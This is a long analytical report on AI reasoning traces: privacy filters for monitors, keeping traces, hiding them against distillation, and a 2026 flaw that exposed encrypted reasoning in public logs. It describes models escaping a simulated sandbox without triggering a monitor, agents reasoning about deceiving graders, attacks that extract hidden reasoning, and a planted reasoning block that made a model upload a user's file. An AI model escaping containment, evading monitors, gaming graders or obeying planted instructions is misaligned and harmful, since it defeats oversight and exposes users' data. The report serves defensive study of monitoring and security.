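Recall is the share of leaks that a filter catches. The risk-weighted score also accounts for false alarms and how much harm each type of data could do. Ahrend and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each of the 11 types of data, which is high only if a filter catches most leaks and most of its alarms are correct. They then averaged the scores, giving names, sex, job titles and employers a weight of 1; dates of birth, phone numbers, email addresses and two kinds of device address a weight of 3; and credit card and social security numbers a weight of 9.

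With these weights, the two most dangerous types account for 18 of the 37 points available, and the four mildest account for 4. So Claude Opus scored lower than GLiNER2 despite catching far more leaks, because it occasionally missed a card or social security number, which GLiNER2 was better at catching. A developer with other priorities, such as hiding patients' names, might reasonably choose other weights and prefer Opus.

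No filter was best for every model. Claude Opus scored above 0.99 on text from Llama and Mixtral but only 0.26 on text from DeepSeek-R1, where simple pattern rules scored highest, at 0.64. GLiNER2 was best on text from o3 and from Opus itself. Ahrend and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning puts personal details in unusual contexts that filters fail to recognise, but they didn't test this. Developers therefore can't assume a filter that works on one model will work on its successor.

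A judge also reads the original trace, so it can leak the personal data in it. Ahrend and colleagues found during development that their judge could give wordy replies that risked leaking the data again, so they had to restrict it to a fixed output format.

### What a monitor can still detect

The experiments measured what the filters removed, but not whether a safety monitor could still work with the remaining text. That probably depends on how the filter replaces the personal data it finds. Suppose an insurance company's agent is about to send a customer's medical file to the wrong law firm. The names and the trace are invented.

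| Version | Trace | What a monitor can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Ruth Adler wants her medical file sent to her solicitor. Her account lists Hart & Lowe. The request came from Hart & Rowe, so I'll send it there. I'm supposed to confirm the recipient first, but that would delay the ticket. | The agent is skipping a check and has the wrong firm. The similar names suggest a mix-up or an impostor. |
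| Blanks | ■■■ wants her medical file sent to her solicitor. Her account lists ■■■. The request came from ■■■, so I'll send it there. I'm supposed to confirm the recipient first, but that would delay the ticket. | The agent is skipping a check. The two firms could be the same one. |
| Consistent pseudonyms | Customer 1 wants her medical file sent to her solicitor. Her account lists Firm 1. The request came from Firm 2, so I'll send it there. I'm supposed to confirm the recipient first, but that would delay the ticket. | The agent is skipping a check and has the wrong firm. Nothing shows that the names are similar. |

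The agent's reason for skipping the check appears in all three versions because it contains no personal data. Blanks are therefore good enough for a monitor that looks for stated intentions, such as a plan to cheat. They are not good enough when detecting the fault depends on knowing how people and organisations are related, as it usually does when an agent discloses something to the wrong party.

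Pseudonyms preserve those relationships only if the filter assigns them correctly. If it treated "Hart & Rowe" as a misspelling of "Hart & Lowe" and gave both the same label, the mistake would disappear from the record. The labels also have to match those in the log of the agent's actions, or the monitor can't tell where the file went. Keeping the same labels across many conversations would help a monitor notice that one firm was receiving many customers' files, but it would also let a reader build a profile of Customer 1 and perhaps work out who she is. Somebody also has to keep and protect the key that links labels to names.

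A model trained for discretion might have written only that the customer wants her file sent to her solicitor and that it will reply to the firm that asked. This text is as private as the masked trace, but no version with the names exists. An investigator with good reason to see the names in a masked trace could ask for the raw one. With the discreet trace, the investigator would have to reconstruct the error from the prompt and the action log, if the company had kept them.

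A simple program could catch the error here without a reasoning trace, by comparing the recipient with the firm on the account. Many harmful actions are harder to check. 凤凰网 reports a UK AISI experiment in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts their actions, while a monitor saw only what they did. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. The institute was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The figures show that monitoring actions alone is becoming less reliable, but not how much a monitor would have gained by also reading the traces.

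### Keeping traces

A monitor has to read a reasoning trace, and an investigator needs someone to have kept it. UK AISI counts both as part of oversight. But Das and colleagues warn that developers commonly log traces and store them in analytics systems, which turns temporary reasoning about a user into a lasting collection of sensitive data. Some business customers also require AI providers to keep none of their data.

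The Hugging Face break-in shows the value of stored traces. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its monitoring of reasoning would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. It wasn't, so investigators had to rely on saved transcripts. Those transcripts existed because the break-in happened during OpenAI's own test, where no customer had been promised deletion. If a similar break-in happened in a customer's account under a no-retention agreement, investigators might have no transcripts to examine.

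Developers can reduce the conflict by using automated monitors that read every trace as the model produces it and keep only a verdict, so that no employee sees the data. Confidential computing, in which hardware shields data even while a program is working on it, could strengthen that protection. But if the system deletes a trace after the monitor flags it, nobody can check whether the flag was right.

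Human reviewers can judge context better, but using them means showing a stranger what the user wrote. UK AISI describes monitoring that triggers either automated safeguards or human review, so people read only flagged cases, though there can still be many of these. Yong and colleagues set their monitor to raise a false alarm on about 5 per cent of innocent traces. At that rate, a service handling a million innocent traces a day would send about 50,000 of them to reviewers. A higher threshold for flagging would protect more users' privacy but miss more misconduct.

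Aggregate analysis reveals the least about individuals. Analysts see only totals or broad patterns, for instance that agents are skipping recipient checks twice as often as last month. This can expose a fault that affects many customers, but it can't explain a single incident. A rare, serious incident may not show up in the totals. To produce the totals, a system also has to read the individual traces, even if it deletes them straight afterwards.

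A workable compromise would be to have an automated monitor read every trace, then delete the unflagged ones quickly and keep the flagged ones longer under restricted access. The main weakness is that if the monitor missed misconduct, the trace would be gone by the time anybody noticed the harm.

A customer might prefer to run the monitor itself so that the developer doesn't have to keep or review anything, but developers' current products often prevent this. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which checked the developers' documentation in May, OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning but not the raw traces. Anthropic can return the full text or a summary, but its Fable and Mythos models return neither by default. Google shows its models' reasoning in a developer console. These settings control what customers see, and customers can't tell from them what the developer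 keeps. A hospital that uses OpenAI's models can mask or delete its own copy of the summaries, but it has to rely on OpenAI to monitor the full reasoning.

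## Why developers withhold reasoning: copying by distillation

The hospital can read only summaries because of a choice OpenAI made in September 2024, when it released o1, its first reasoning model, and showed users a model-written summary instead of the reasoning trace. In its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI said it hoped to monitor the trace for problems such as manipulation of the user, and thought this would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely. It therefore wouldn't train the trace to follow company policy or please users, and it didn't want users to see a trace without that training. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage", and admitted that hiding the trace had disadvantages.

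For a while, other developers were more open. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, displayed its full trace, and its licence let anyone train other models on it. Anthropic showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month later. But in May 2025 Anthropic and Google began replacing raw reasoning with summaries. When *Beyond Training* checked the documentation in May 2026, a few exceptions remained. By mid-2026, none of the three companies displayed the plain text of its newest models' reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's industry issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* describes hiding the full trace as typical practice.

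In 2024, OpenAI listed competitive advantage as one of its reasons for withholding reasoning. When OpenAI and Anthropic defended the practice in the autumn of 2026, they wrote mainly about copying, which they presented as a danger to the public as well as to themselves.

### How a student learns from a trace

To distil a model, a developer gives it (the teacher) many tasks, saves its responses, and trains a student model to reproduce them. Much of this is legitimate. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and some, including OpenAI, offer customers tools for it. OpenAI calls systematic copying without permission "adversarial distillation".

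In the usual method, the student sees a task *x* and has to predict the teacher's trace *t* and answer *y*, one token at a time. Training reduces the loss

L = −log p(t, y | x),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's text. The loss is a sum of penalties, one for each token, and a penalty is large when the student thought that token unlikely given everything before it. If the copier has only the answer, *t* drops out of the formula. For a physics problem whose answer is a single number, the student is then corrected on that number and on none of the steps that lead to it.

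A trace provides many more corrections. DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged about 6,100 tokens on the questions used in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026). Summaries fall in between. Those of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, were typically about a quarter as long as the hidden trace. In one example, the summary for a vector problem listed the steps of computing two vectors, setting them in proportion and solving the equations, but contained no calculations.

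Training on answers alone can even make a student model worse. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test fell from 71.2 to 61.0 per cent after training on R1's answers. Qwen's makers had apparently already optimised the model for that test, which left more room for its score to fall. Anthropic compared training on full traces with training on summaries, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher. Students trained on full traces scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and those trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent, according to the Chinese financial news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026).

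### OpenAI's comparison

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes a similar experiment on more dangerous skills. The fullest account of its figures is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). The teacher, a model of the GPT-6 Astra class, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model, one on the summaries that users see and one on the full traces, then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning.

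Two cybersecurity tests measured the result. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components. The scores below come from the runs that allowed the students the most reasoning, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count.

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries (%) | Trained on full traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
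| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student trained on full traces scored higher in all of these comparisons, but not when reasoning was limited. With about 16,000 tokens, after reinforcement learning, it scored 13.6 per cent on ExploitBench, while the student trained on summaries scored 18.0 per cent. The full traces may have taught the student to reason at length, which is a handicap when it has to stop early.

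The table also shows that a copier with enough computing power can make up much of the difference even when traces are hidden. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored higher than the student trained on traces did without it, by a wide margin on SEC-bench Pro. OpenAI concludes that protecting traces limits how much ability a copier can transfer, which is a fair reading of the 8-to-10-point gap. It says it will repeat the test with other students and training methods. Both this experiment and Anthropic's come from companies that benefit from the conclusion, but their results agree with each other and with earlier academic work on learning from traces.

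### Abilities without safeguards

The safety argument for hiding traces is that a student model can copy an ability without copying the safeguards around it. A developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate filters on the traffic. The filters aren't part of the model, so distillation can't copy them. The student might learn to refuse if the copied responses included refusals, but a copier mostly collects useful answers.

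In OpenAI's experiment, the teacher did only authorised programming and defensive work, yet the student became better at exploiting software weaknesses when trained on the teacher's exact traces. Refusing harmful requests therefore doesn't by itself stop a copier from acquiring harmful skills, because permitted work teaches many of the same things. OpenAI makes a similar point about biology, where help with research can also help somebody trying to make a pathogen.

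Whether copied models lack safeguards depends on who makes them. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) predicted that such models were unlikely to retain them. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said that developers had released distilled models without proportionate protection, and accused the Chinese developer Zhipu of distilling the cyber abilities of leading American models. But a copier can add its own safeguards, and a developer who reaches the same ability independently can also release a model without any. The distinctive harm of copying is that it lets developers release capable models without safeguards sooner and more cheaply.

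It is hard to establish how much sooner. CNAS, which favours strong action against distillation, argues that Chinese companies would be unlikely to invest so much in it if it didn't help. It also explains that nobody has measured the gain because that would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Chinese models do relatively well on science and coding tests and worse on abstract puzzles. That pattern would fit heavy distillation, but CNAS acknowledges that it would fit equally well if developers were concentrating on economically useful skills.

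### The campaign of July 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* disclosed a large-scale attempt to collect hidden reasoning. The activity began at a low level on 1 July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern on 24 and 25 July, and that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. The users exploited a flaw in how OpenAI handled encrypted reasoning, which outside researchers also reported in August. OpenAI says the users did not break the encryption itself or reach stored conversations.

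The figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. CNAS cites estimates by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that imply 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per prompt in an earlier campaign against Google. At that rate, the 16,000 requests would have produced at most 400 million tokens, even if all had worked. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for the comparable stage of training R1. By this rough comparison, two days of this activity would not have been enough to copy a leading model's reasoning wholesale, though the campaign lasted longer than that and could have targeted particular skills.

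OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Johnson asked Moonshot for comment but reported no reply, and the company appears to have made no public response since.

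The closest thing to a reply to OpenAI's disclosure came three weeks before it, from China's Ministry of Commerce. On 9 September, the ministry rejected accusations by American security agencies against six Chinese AI companies. Anthropic had also accused three of the six, including Moonshot. The ministry said that the claims had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

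Anthropic had disclosed somewhat more in February, when it attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. It said that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic didn't publish the data, so outsiders can't check that claim either, but they know what kind of evidence it relied on. OpenAI didn't explain the reasoning behind its attribution, so readers have to take it on trust.

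### How well the new defences work

OpenAI has since tightened its protection. It trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to obtain their reasoning, runs classifiers on requests and responses, and looks for accounts that act together. It now takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

OpenAI tested the protection of individual requests by having six AI models play the attacker. The models had only the information an outside user would have, and could change tactics in response to what they saw. The table gives their average success rate.

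| What the attacker tried to obtain | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards (%) | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9 | 0.9 |

This is a large improvement, but OpenAI ran the test itself. Both the model and the safeguards changed between the two columns, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. Real attackers may also find tactics that the six models missed. A rate of 0.2 per cent still means one success in 500 attacks. That hardly matters with a single curious user, but an operation with thousands of accounts could collect many successes, so OpenAI needs to find the groups as well.

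Anthropic used a more direct measure of the problem, the amount of reasoning that distillers were extracting from its service, and reported a reduction of 90 to 99 per cent. The company called this early evidence, and the figure covers only the extraction it detects.

Protections against distillation also burden honest customers. GPT-6.2 discards earlier reasoning if a developer's software alters the conversation that came before it, for instance by shortening an old message to save money. The model then has to reason again, which takes longer, costs more and can produce a worse answer. Anthropic also required some developers to change their software, and it charges for requests that its filters block, including those blocked by mistake, which it puts at under 0.1 per cent. 日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI's report gives no such rate, so customers can't tell how often its stricter protection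 blocks legitimate work.

### What customers lose

In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, a response to the November report, AI and robotics specialist O’Shei (2026) objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what their AI agents have done. OpenAI does bill for hidden reasoning, so a customer of GPT-5.4 mini might pay for four tokens of reasoning for every one in the summary. The customer can see the total but can't check whether the model used those tokens to work on the problem or to repeat itself.

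O’Shei's other complaint matters more for safety. He argues that the first sign that an agent is going wrong often appears in its trace, and that without the trace a faulty process runs longer before anybody notices. He offers no measurements, but OpenAI's 2025 tests of monitors with and without access to traces support him. A summary is a poor replacement because, in condensing several thousand words of reasoning, it could easily leave out the one sentence in which an agent decides to skip an approval.

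OpenAI still reads the traces it hides from customers. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls preserving the ability to monitor reasoning a core goal of its research, and outside evaluators sometimes get access too. Hiding traces from customers may even help monitoring, because it removes the pressure on the developer to tidy them up, which worried Korbak and colleagues. OpenAI gave this as one of its reasons for hiding traces in 2024.

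But the developer and the customer look for different faults. OpenAI can watch for sabotage or an attempt to escape a sandbox, but it can't easily know that a particular company requires two signatures on any payment over $10,000, or that a certain folder must never be shared outside the company. The customer knows these rules but can't see the reasoning in which an agent decides to ignore them. The developer's monitor also has to be running to protect anyone, and it wasn't running during the Hugging Face break-in.

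Customers also can't easily tell whether the developer is protecting the public or its market share. OpenAI's revised usage policies, which took effect on the day of its November report, forbid using its models to help build a substitute for them. The ban applies even to copiers with excellent safeguards, so safety alone can't explain it. In its February post, Anthropic mentions the danger of bioweapons but also complains that distillation lets foreign laboratories close America's competitive lead.

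Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose paid traffic ran to trillions of tokens. That doesn't settle whether its motive is safety or competition, since a company might also give up some sales now to avoid strengthening a rival. Both motives would lead to the same policy in nearly every case. The exception would be if a developer could show traces to customers who pose no risk of copying. Refusing even then would be hard to defend on safety grounds.

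### Traces that people can read but students can't use

Hiding the trace only partly protects a model from being copied. Zhang and colleagues found that student models can acquire much of a model's reasoning ability from the answers and summaries that remain visible. This weakens the case for secrecy and gives more reason to look for something between a full trace and a summary.

One approach is to make the trace worse training material while keeping it readable. A model normally picks each token according to how likely the candidates are. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) shifts those odds towards tokens that would harm a student trained on them, within limits that keep the teacher's own answers accurate. In a talk, Zico Kolter, who worked on the method, described a result in which the teacher was 80 per cent accurate and students trained on the altered traces reached about 45 per cent,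 compared with 62 per cent without the method.

The traces stayed mostly readable but contained strange fragments, such as pieces of computer protocol in a problem about schoolchildren's money. This is a serious drawback for an overseer, who would find apparent signs of malfunction everywhere and might learn to ignore the real ones. The method also changes the trace as the model writes it, so the developer's own monitor has to read the altered text. Kolter expected a copier could get around the method by filtering.

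Developers could rewrite a copy of the reasoning for customers and keep the original for the monitor, but customers would have to trust the rewriting. A kind of output that is useful to customers may also be useful to imitators, which is a deeper problem. Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Distillation Game* that the outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate. An explanation that lets a person follow the argument also gives much of that argument to a student model.

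Researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, but a copier can keep training. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) added reinforcement learning, and some defences that had seemed effective failed. They conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it reveals enough for someone to reconstruct the reasoning approximately, which a readable rewrite almost has to do. OpenAI's student models still differed after reinforcement learning, but OpenAI used only a light round of it. Until someone tests a rewriting method against a copier who keeps training, a low student score right after distillation is weak evidence that the method works.

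Rewriting might work better if it kept the sentences about intentions and rules word for word and condensed the rest of the trace. An overseer often needs only those sentences, such as an admission that the agent is skipping a check, while a copier wants the technical steps, such as how the model narrowed down a software fault. This approach would help less when the problem is in the technical work itself, and a developer would have to measure how much misconduct a monitor still caught.

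American security agencies recommend the narrower measure of changing responses only when a developer suspects distillation. Most customers would then notice nothing, but one flagged by mistake might receive worse reasoning without knowing why. Javaheri and colleagues also see more promise in defences that consider many requests together, because copying takes many requests and inspecting one's own agent usually doesn't. A developer could also run checks written by customers on the raw trace and return only the results. The company with the two-signature rule would then get an alert when its agent planned to break it. Very little reasoning would leave the developer's systems, but the customer couldn't independently confirm that an alert was right or that the monitor had missed nothing.

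## Encrypted reasoning in public logs: the August 2026 disclosure

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' reasoning traces from customers but still send them the full traces in encrypted blocks. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering the contents of more than 300,000 of these blocks from logs that people had posted online. Some blocks contained passwords and personal details that the people who posted them could not see.

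### Why customers hold reasoning they can't read

When a company's software uses one of these models, it sends each exchange as a separate request. The model retains nothing between requests, so the software has to resend the conversation so far. A reasoning model also benefits from receiving its earlier reasoning. For example, an agent might request a customer's order history and have to wait while the company's software fetches it. When the history arrives in the next request, the earlier reasoning shows the agent why it was needed. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide for developers, recommends passing earlier reasoning back because this improves results and lowers costs.

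The provider can encrypt the reasoning and send it to the customer as a block of unreadable text, rather than store the reasoning on its own servers between requests. The customer's software keeps the block and returns it with the next request, and the provider decrypts it for the model. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* describes the block as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, of which customers see at most a summary. Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar arrangement, in which customers must return the block exactly as they received it.

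This design saves the provider the cost of storage. It also suits customers who don't want the provider to keep their data, because the lasting copy of the reasoning is in their own records.

The encryption stopped customers from reading the blocks, and providers rejected any altered block. But providers did not tie the blocks to the user or conversation that produced them, so other people could recover their contents.

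### From a weekend project to a fix

The cryptographer Matthew Green published the first warning, *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), on 29 May. He had noticed the encrypted reasoning blocks when an error message appeared while he was setting up an AI agent. He found that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted blocks from other sessions and even other accounts, and inferred that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers. This worried him most for customers who had asked for no data retention, because the same key would protect their reasoning and everyone else's.

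Green recovered very little. In one test, a social security number from one session appeared in a session on a different account. But the models mostly did not reveal information he had told them to keep secret, and he called the project mostly "disappointing."

Matthew Green reported his findings to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI told him it could not reproduce them, and he sent his scripts too late to change that. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation. Panfilov and colleagues later wrote that the providers had acknowledged no security implications, but by Green's account only Anthropic gave that answer. Green thought Anthropic's decision was reasonable but still advised both companies to fix the blocks, arguing that it is better to patch holes "before you see the water coming through them".

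In early July, Panfilov and colleagues showed that others could reliably recover reasoning in bulk, including from Google's models. Before publishing, they gave full details to the three companies and to Microsoft and Hugging Face. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and the researchers then found that their attacks no longer worked. In a companion post, they describe the vulnerability as "largely" mitigated, which is fair because other attacks might still work.

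The response in May looks worse in hindsight because the distillation campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September exploited the same weakness. The campaign began on 1 July, about a month after Green's post. The dates don't show that anyone learned of the flaw from him, but a fix in June might have prevented much of the campaign.

### What the logs contained

Developers often publish records of AI agents at work so others can check or continue an experiment. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered the text of 315,320 encrypted reasoning blocks. About three quarters came from OpenAI's models and the rest from Anthropic's.

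One AI model then searched the recovered text for sensitive items, using deliberately broad criteria, and flagged 27,165 blocks. A second model checked 6,950 of them to rule out placeholders, variable names and other false alarms. It confirmed real items in 1,028, or 0.3 per cent of all the blocks recovered. The true share is higher if any of the flagged blocks it did not check held real data.

The rate is much higher per session than per block. At least one real item appeared in 328 sessions, or 4.9 per cent. The average session contained 47 blocks, so even a rare leak had many chances to occur. Because people usually publish whole sessions rather than single blocks, 4.9 per cent better reflects the risk they took. But both percentages include benchmark sessions, in which an agent works through a standard test, and some of the personal data in those sessions belonged to invented people.

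This is also why the paper contains several totals. Its abstract gives 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials. These figures include the benchmark sessions and count distinct values, so a password that appeared 20 times counts once. The body gives 912, which adds 363 technical identifiers, such as file paths and internal web addresses. A small "other" category brings the total to 941, or 704 without the benchmark sessions.

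| Kind of item | All sessions | Genuine user sessions | Genuine sessions, found only in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

Removing the benchmark sessions has the largest effect on personal information: all nine payment cards, for example, came from them. The genuine sessions still yielded 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 30 personal email addresses, 130 names and 36 postal addresses. Half of the 704 items are technical identifiers, mostly file paths, which usually matter far less than a password. The second model counted a credential as real if it had the right form, even if the log contained signs that it had since been cancelled, so the figures don't show how many of the 62 keys still worked.

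The researchers had no original traces to compare with their recovered text. In a separate test on programming problems, between 82 and 89 per cent of recovered traces were within 5 per cent of the length the provider had billed for, but a similar length doesn't prove that the wording is correct. The logs provide better evidence, because 640 of the 704 items also appeared in the visible part of the session. The other 64 can't be confirmed this way.

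### Why cleaning the logs failed

Many people who publish logs first search them for names and passwords, but they can search only the text they can read. If a developer replaced a password with asterisks throughout the visible conversation, the original could remain in an encrypted block, where neither the developer nor any search tool would find it.

Asking the agent to remove the secrets from a session could make matters worse, because the agent reread the history and listed the secrets in its hidden reasoning. In one published session, an OpenAI coding model preparing software for release on GitHub wrote out the API keys it needed to delete. In another, a user pasted a key into the chat, and a Claude model copied it into its reasoning with a reminder not to repeat it in the reply. Green, Gubri and colleagues had found the same behavior in the laboratory.

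The 64 items that appeared nowhere in the visible chat include 11 API keys. The researchers couldn't tell whether each item had survived a user's attempt to clean the log or had come from the assistant's memory of earlier conversations.

These 64 are the best measure of what the flaw itself exposed in this sample, because anyone could already read the other 640 in the visible log. Panfilov and colleagues reply that the proportion isn't the main concern, because all 62 API keys would still have been in the reasoning even if every user had cleaned the visible text perfectly. This is a valid criticism of the design, but it describes what could have happened to careful users, and most users in this sample weren't careful.

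The researchers expect private logs to be worse, since companies' internal agents handle more sensitive material than people are willing to publish. They didn't test this, and an outsider would need to obtain the logs to do so. Their expectation is still plausible, and a company that had cleaned its logs before sharing them with a contractor would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Storing, binding, deleting or stripping

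One remedy is for the provider to store the reasoning on its own servers and send the customer only a random reference number. A published log would then contain nothing to decrypt. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that this needs more storage and makes the provider's systems considerably more complex. Storing the reasoning also conflicts with the promise in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that the company won't keep eligible customers' prompts or responses after processing a request. A hospital that chose this service to keep patients' details off OpenAI's servers would face less risk from a leaked log, but OpenAI would be storing reasoning that may include those details.

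Binding keeps the encrypted blocks with the customer but makes them useless elsewhere. The simplest version adds the customer's account number to the protected data in each block. When a block comes back, the provider rejects it if this number doesn't match the account making the request. This takes little computation and no storage.

Binding a block to its conversation is harder, because customers have good reasons to change conversations. They delete old messages to save money, try two continuations from the same point, or switch to a cheaper model halfway through. Panfilov and colleagues therefore propose linking each block only to its user, its session and the reasoning just before it. Each new block would carry the value

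H(user ‖ session ‖ H(previous reasoning ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁),

where H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, ‖ means joining texts together, and the salts are extra values mixed in before hashing. A block moved to another session would have the wrong fingerprint, and the provider would reject it. To let customers delete old messages, the scheme would normally check only that the surviving blocks are in the right order. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a later proposal for letting customers verify a provider's work, ties each block to its session, its position and the hidden history in a similar way.

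The account check provides most of the privacy protection for published logs. It stops a stranger who downloads a log from using the blocks, unless the stranger has also stolen access to the account. The conversation check helps less, because a published log often includes the conversation too, and the researchers concede that linking blocks together wouldn't stop somebody who replays a whole session in order. It mainly makes bulk extraction harder, including for users who want to recover the reasoning from their own sessions, which is the distillation problem.

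Providers have adopted some of this. On Anthropic's newest models, a reasoning block is tied to everything that came before it, including the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message. Blocks from some of these models also work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. Anthropic's notice to customers, *Preserved thinking*, says the change is meant to protect against distillation and doesn't present it as a privacy measure. Users still benefit, but when researchers publish a session for others to resume, the reasoning may no longer carry over.

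Binding new blocks doesn't protect the old ones already online, so Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers retire the old keys and refuse to decrypt anything made with them. Customers with paused work would lose its reasoning unless the provider checked that they owned the original sessions and reissued their blocks under the new system. Retiring the keys can't undo past leaks, so the companion post advises people to treat everything in a shared log's reasoning as exposed. That means replacing any password or key the agent handled, even if it never appeared in the visible text.

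More drastically, the provider could delete the reasoning after each turn without sending it to anyone. Several providers already support this. It protects privacy best, because no block remains to leak, but the model then has to work without its earlier reasoning.

Deletion would also remove a record that overseers could use. When a customer has asked for no data retention, the encrypted blocks in the customer's log could be the only surviving copy of an agent's reasoning. With the customer's consent, the provider could decrypt them for an investigator. Retiring the key without a way to reissue old blocks would prevent this too.

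Finally, people can strip the blocks from a log before publishing it, which the researchers recommend whenever an agent has had access to secrets or private information. Readers lose almost nothing, since they couldn't read the blocks anyway, though nobody can then resume the session with its reasoning intact. This approach depends on every user knowing that the blocks exist and what they may contain, but hosting sites or the agents' own software could strip them automatically.

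The best combination for most customers is probably an account check by the provider and automatic stripping whenever a log leaves the company. Neither requires the provider to keep more data, and the customer could keep an unstripped copy in its private records for investigations. Some leakage would remain. The model has to read a block's contents to use them, so somebody may find another way to make it reveal them. Matthew Green also found that the length of a block, or the time the model takes to reply, can reveal something about a secret the model is reasoning over, and better encryption doesn't prevent that.

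### Whether to encrypt reasoning at all

Panfilov and colleagues find arguments for and against encryption. One argument for it is that a model can reason about dangerous information without passing it on. In one demonstration, a model gave carmakers harmless advice on preventing theft, while its hidden reasoning contained details of how thieves steal particular cars. Encryption keeps such details from the public, so developers don't have to train the reasoning itself, which could make it harder to monitor.

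Their first objection to encryption is that users can't find out what a block holds about them or how it affected the agent's decisions, so they can't detect a privacy violation or make an informed choice about sharing a log. Attackers can also hide instructions in a block. In a proof of concept, a planted block led a model to write a script that uploaded the user's presentation to an attacker's server, and nothing in the visible conversation revealed the instruction. Account checks should stop this kind of attack when the block comes from a stranger's account, but users still can't read reasoning about their own data.

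The researchers also doubt that summaries are an adequate substitute. For one mathematics problem, the summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning described a step-by-step derivation, but in the recovered trace the model began by recognising the problem and stating the answer. A customer who relied on that summary would have believed that the model worked out an answer it had recalled. For another problem, the summary of an OpenAI model's reasoning contained no mathematics at all. These are selected examples, and the paper gives no rate for such failures.

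Considering safety alone, Panfilov and colleagues conclude that it would be better for users to see the full reasoning, because a large number of users would notice more than a small group of safety researchers can. Their work gives this some support, since they used the recovered traces to document agents reasoning about how to deceive and about the graders scoring them, in sessions that outsiders could not normally have examined.

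Even if the traces were opened, customers would learn little from some of the reasoning recovered from OpenAI's models because it is so compressed or garbled. In one long attempt to repair an operating system, GPT-5 repeatedly wrote fragments such as "Time soared" and "Stop elegantly". The conclusion also omits Korbak and colleagues' worry that customers' scrutiny would push developers to tidy up the traces.

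More modestly, the researchers suggest that providers consider eventually ending encryption for older models. Competitors would gain less from copying these models, and because their training is finished, public embarrassment is less likely to shape how they reason. But the older models' reasoning might still contain dangerous information, and overseers could learn only a limited amount from it about newer models that reason differently. The companion post leaves open whether providers should encrypt reasoning at all.

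## What a model's internals reveal about its training data and users

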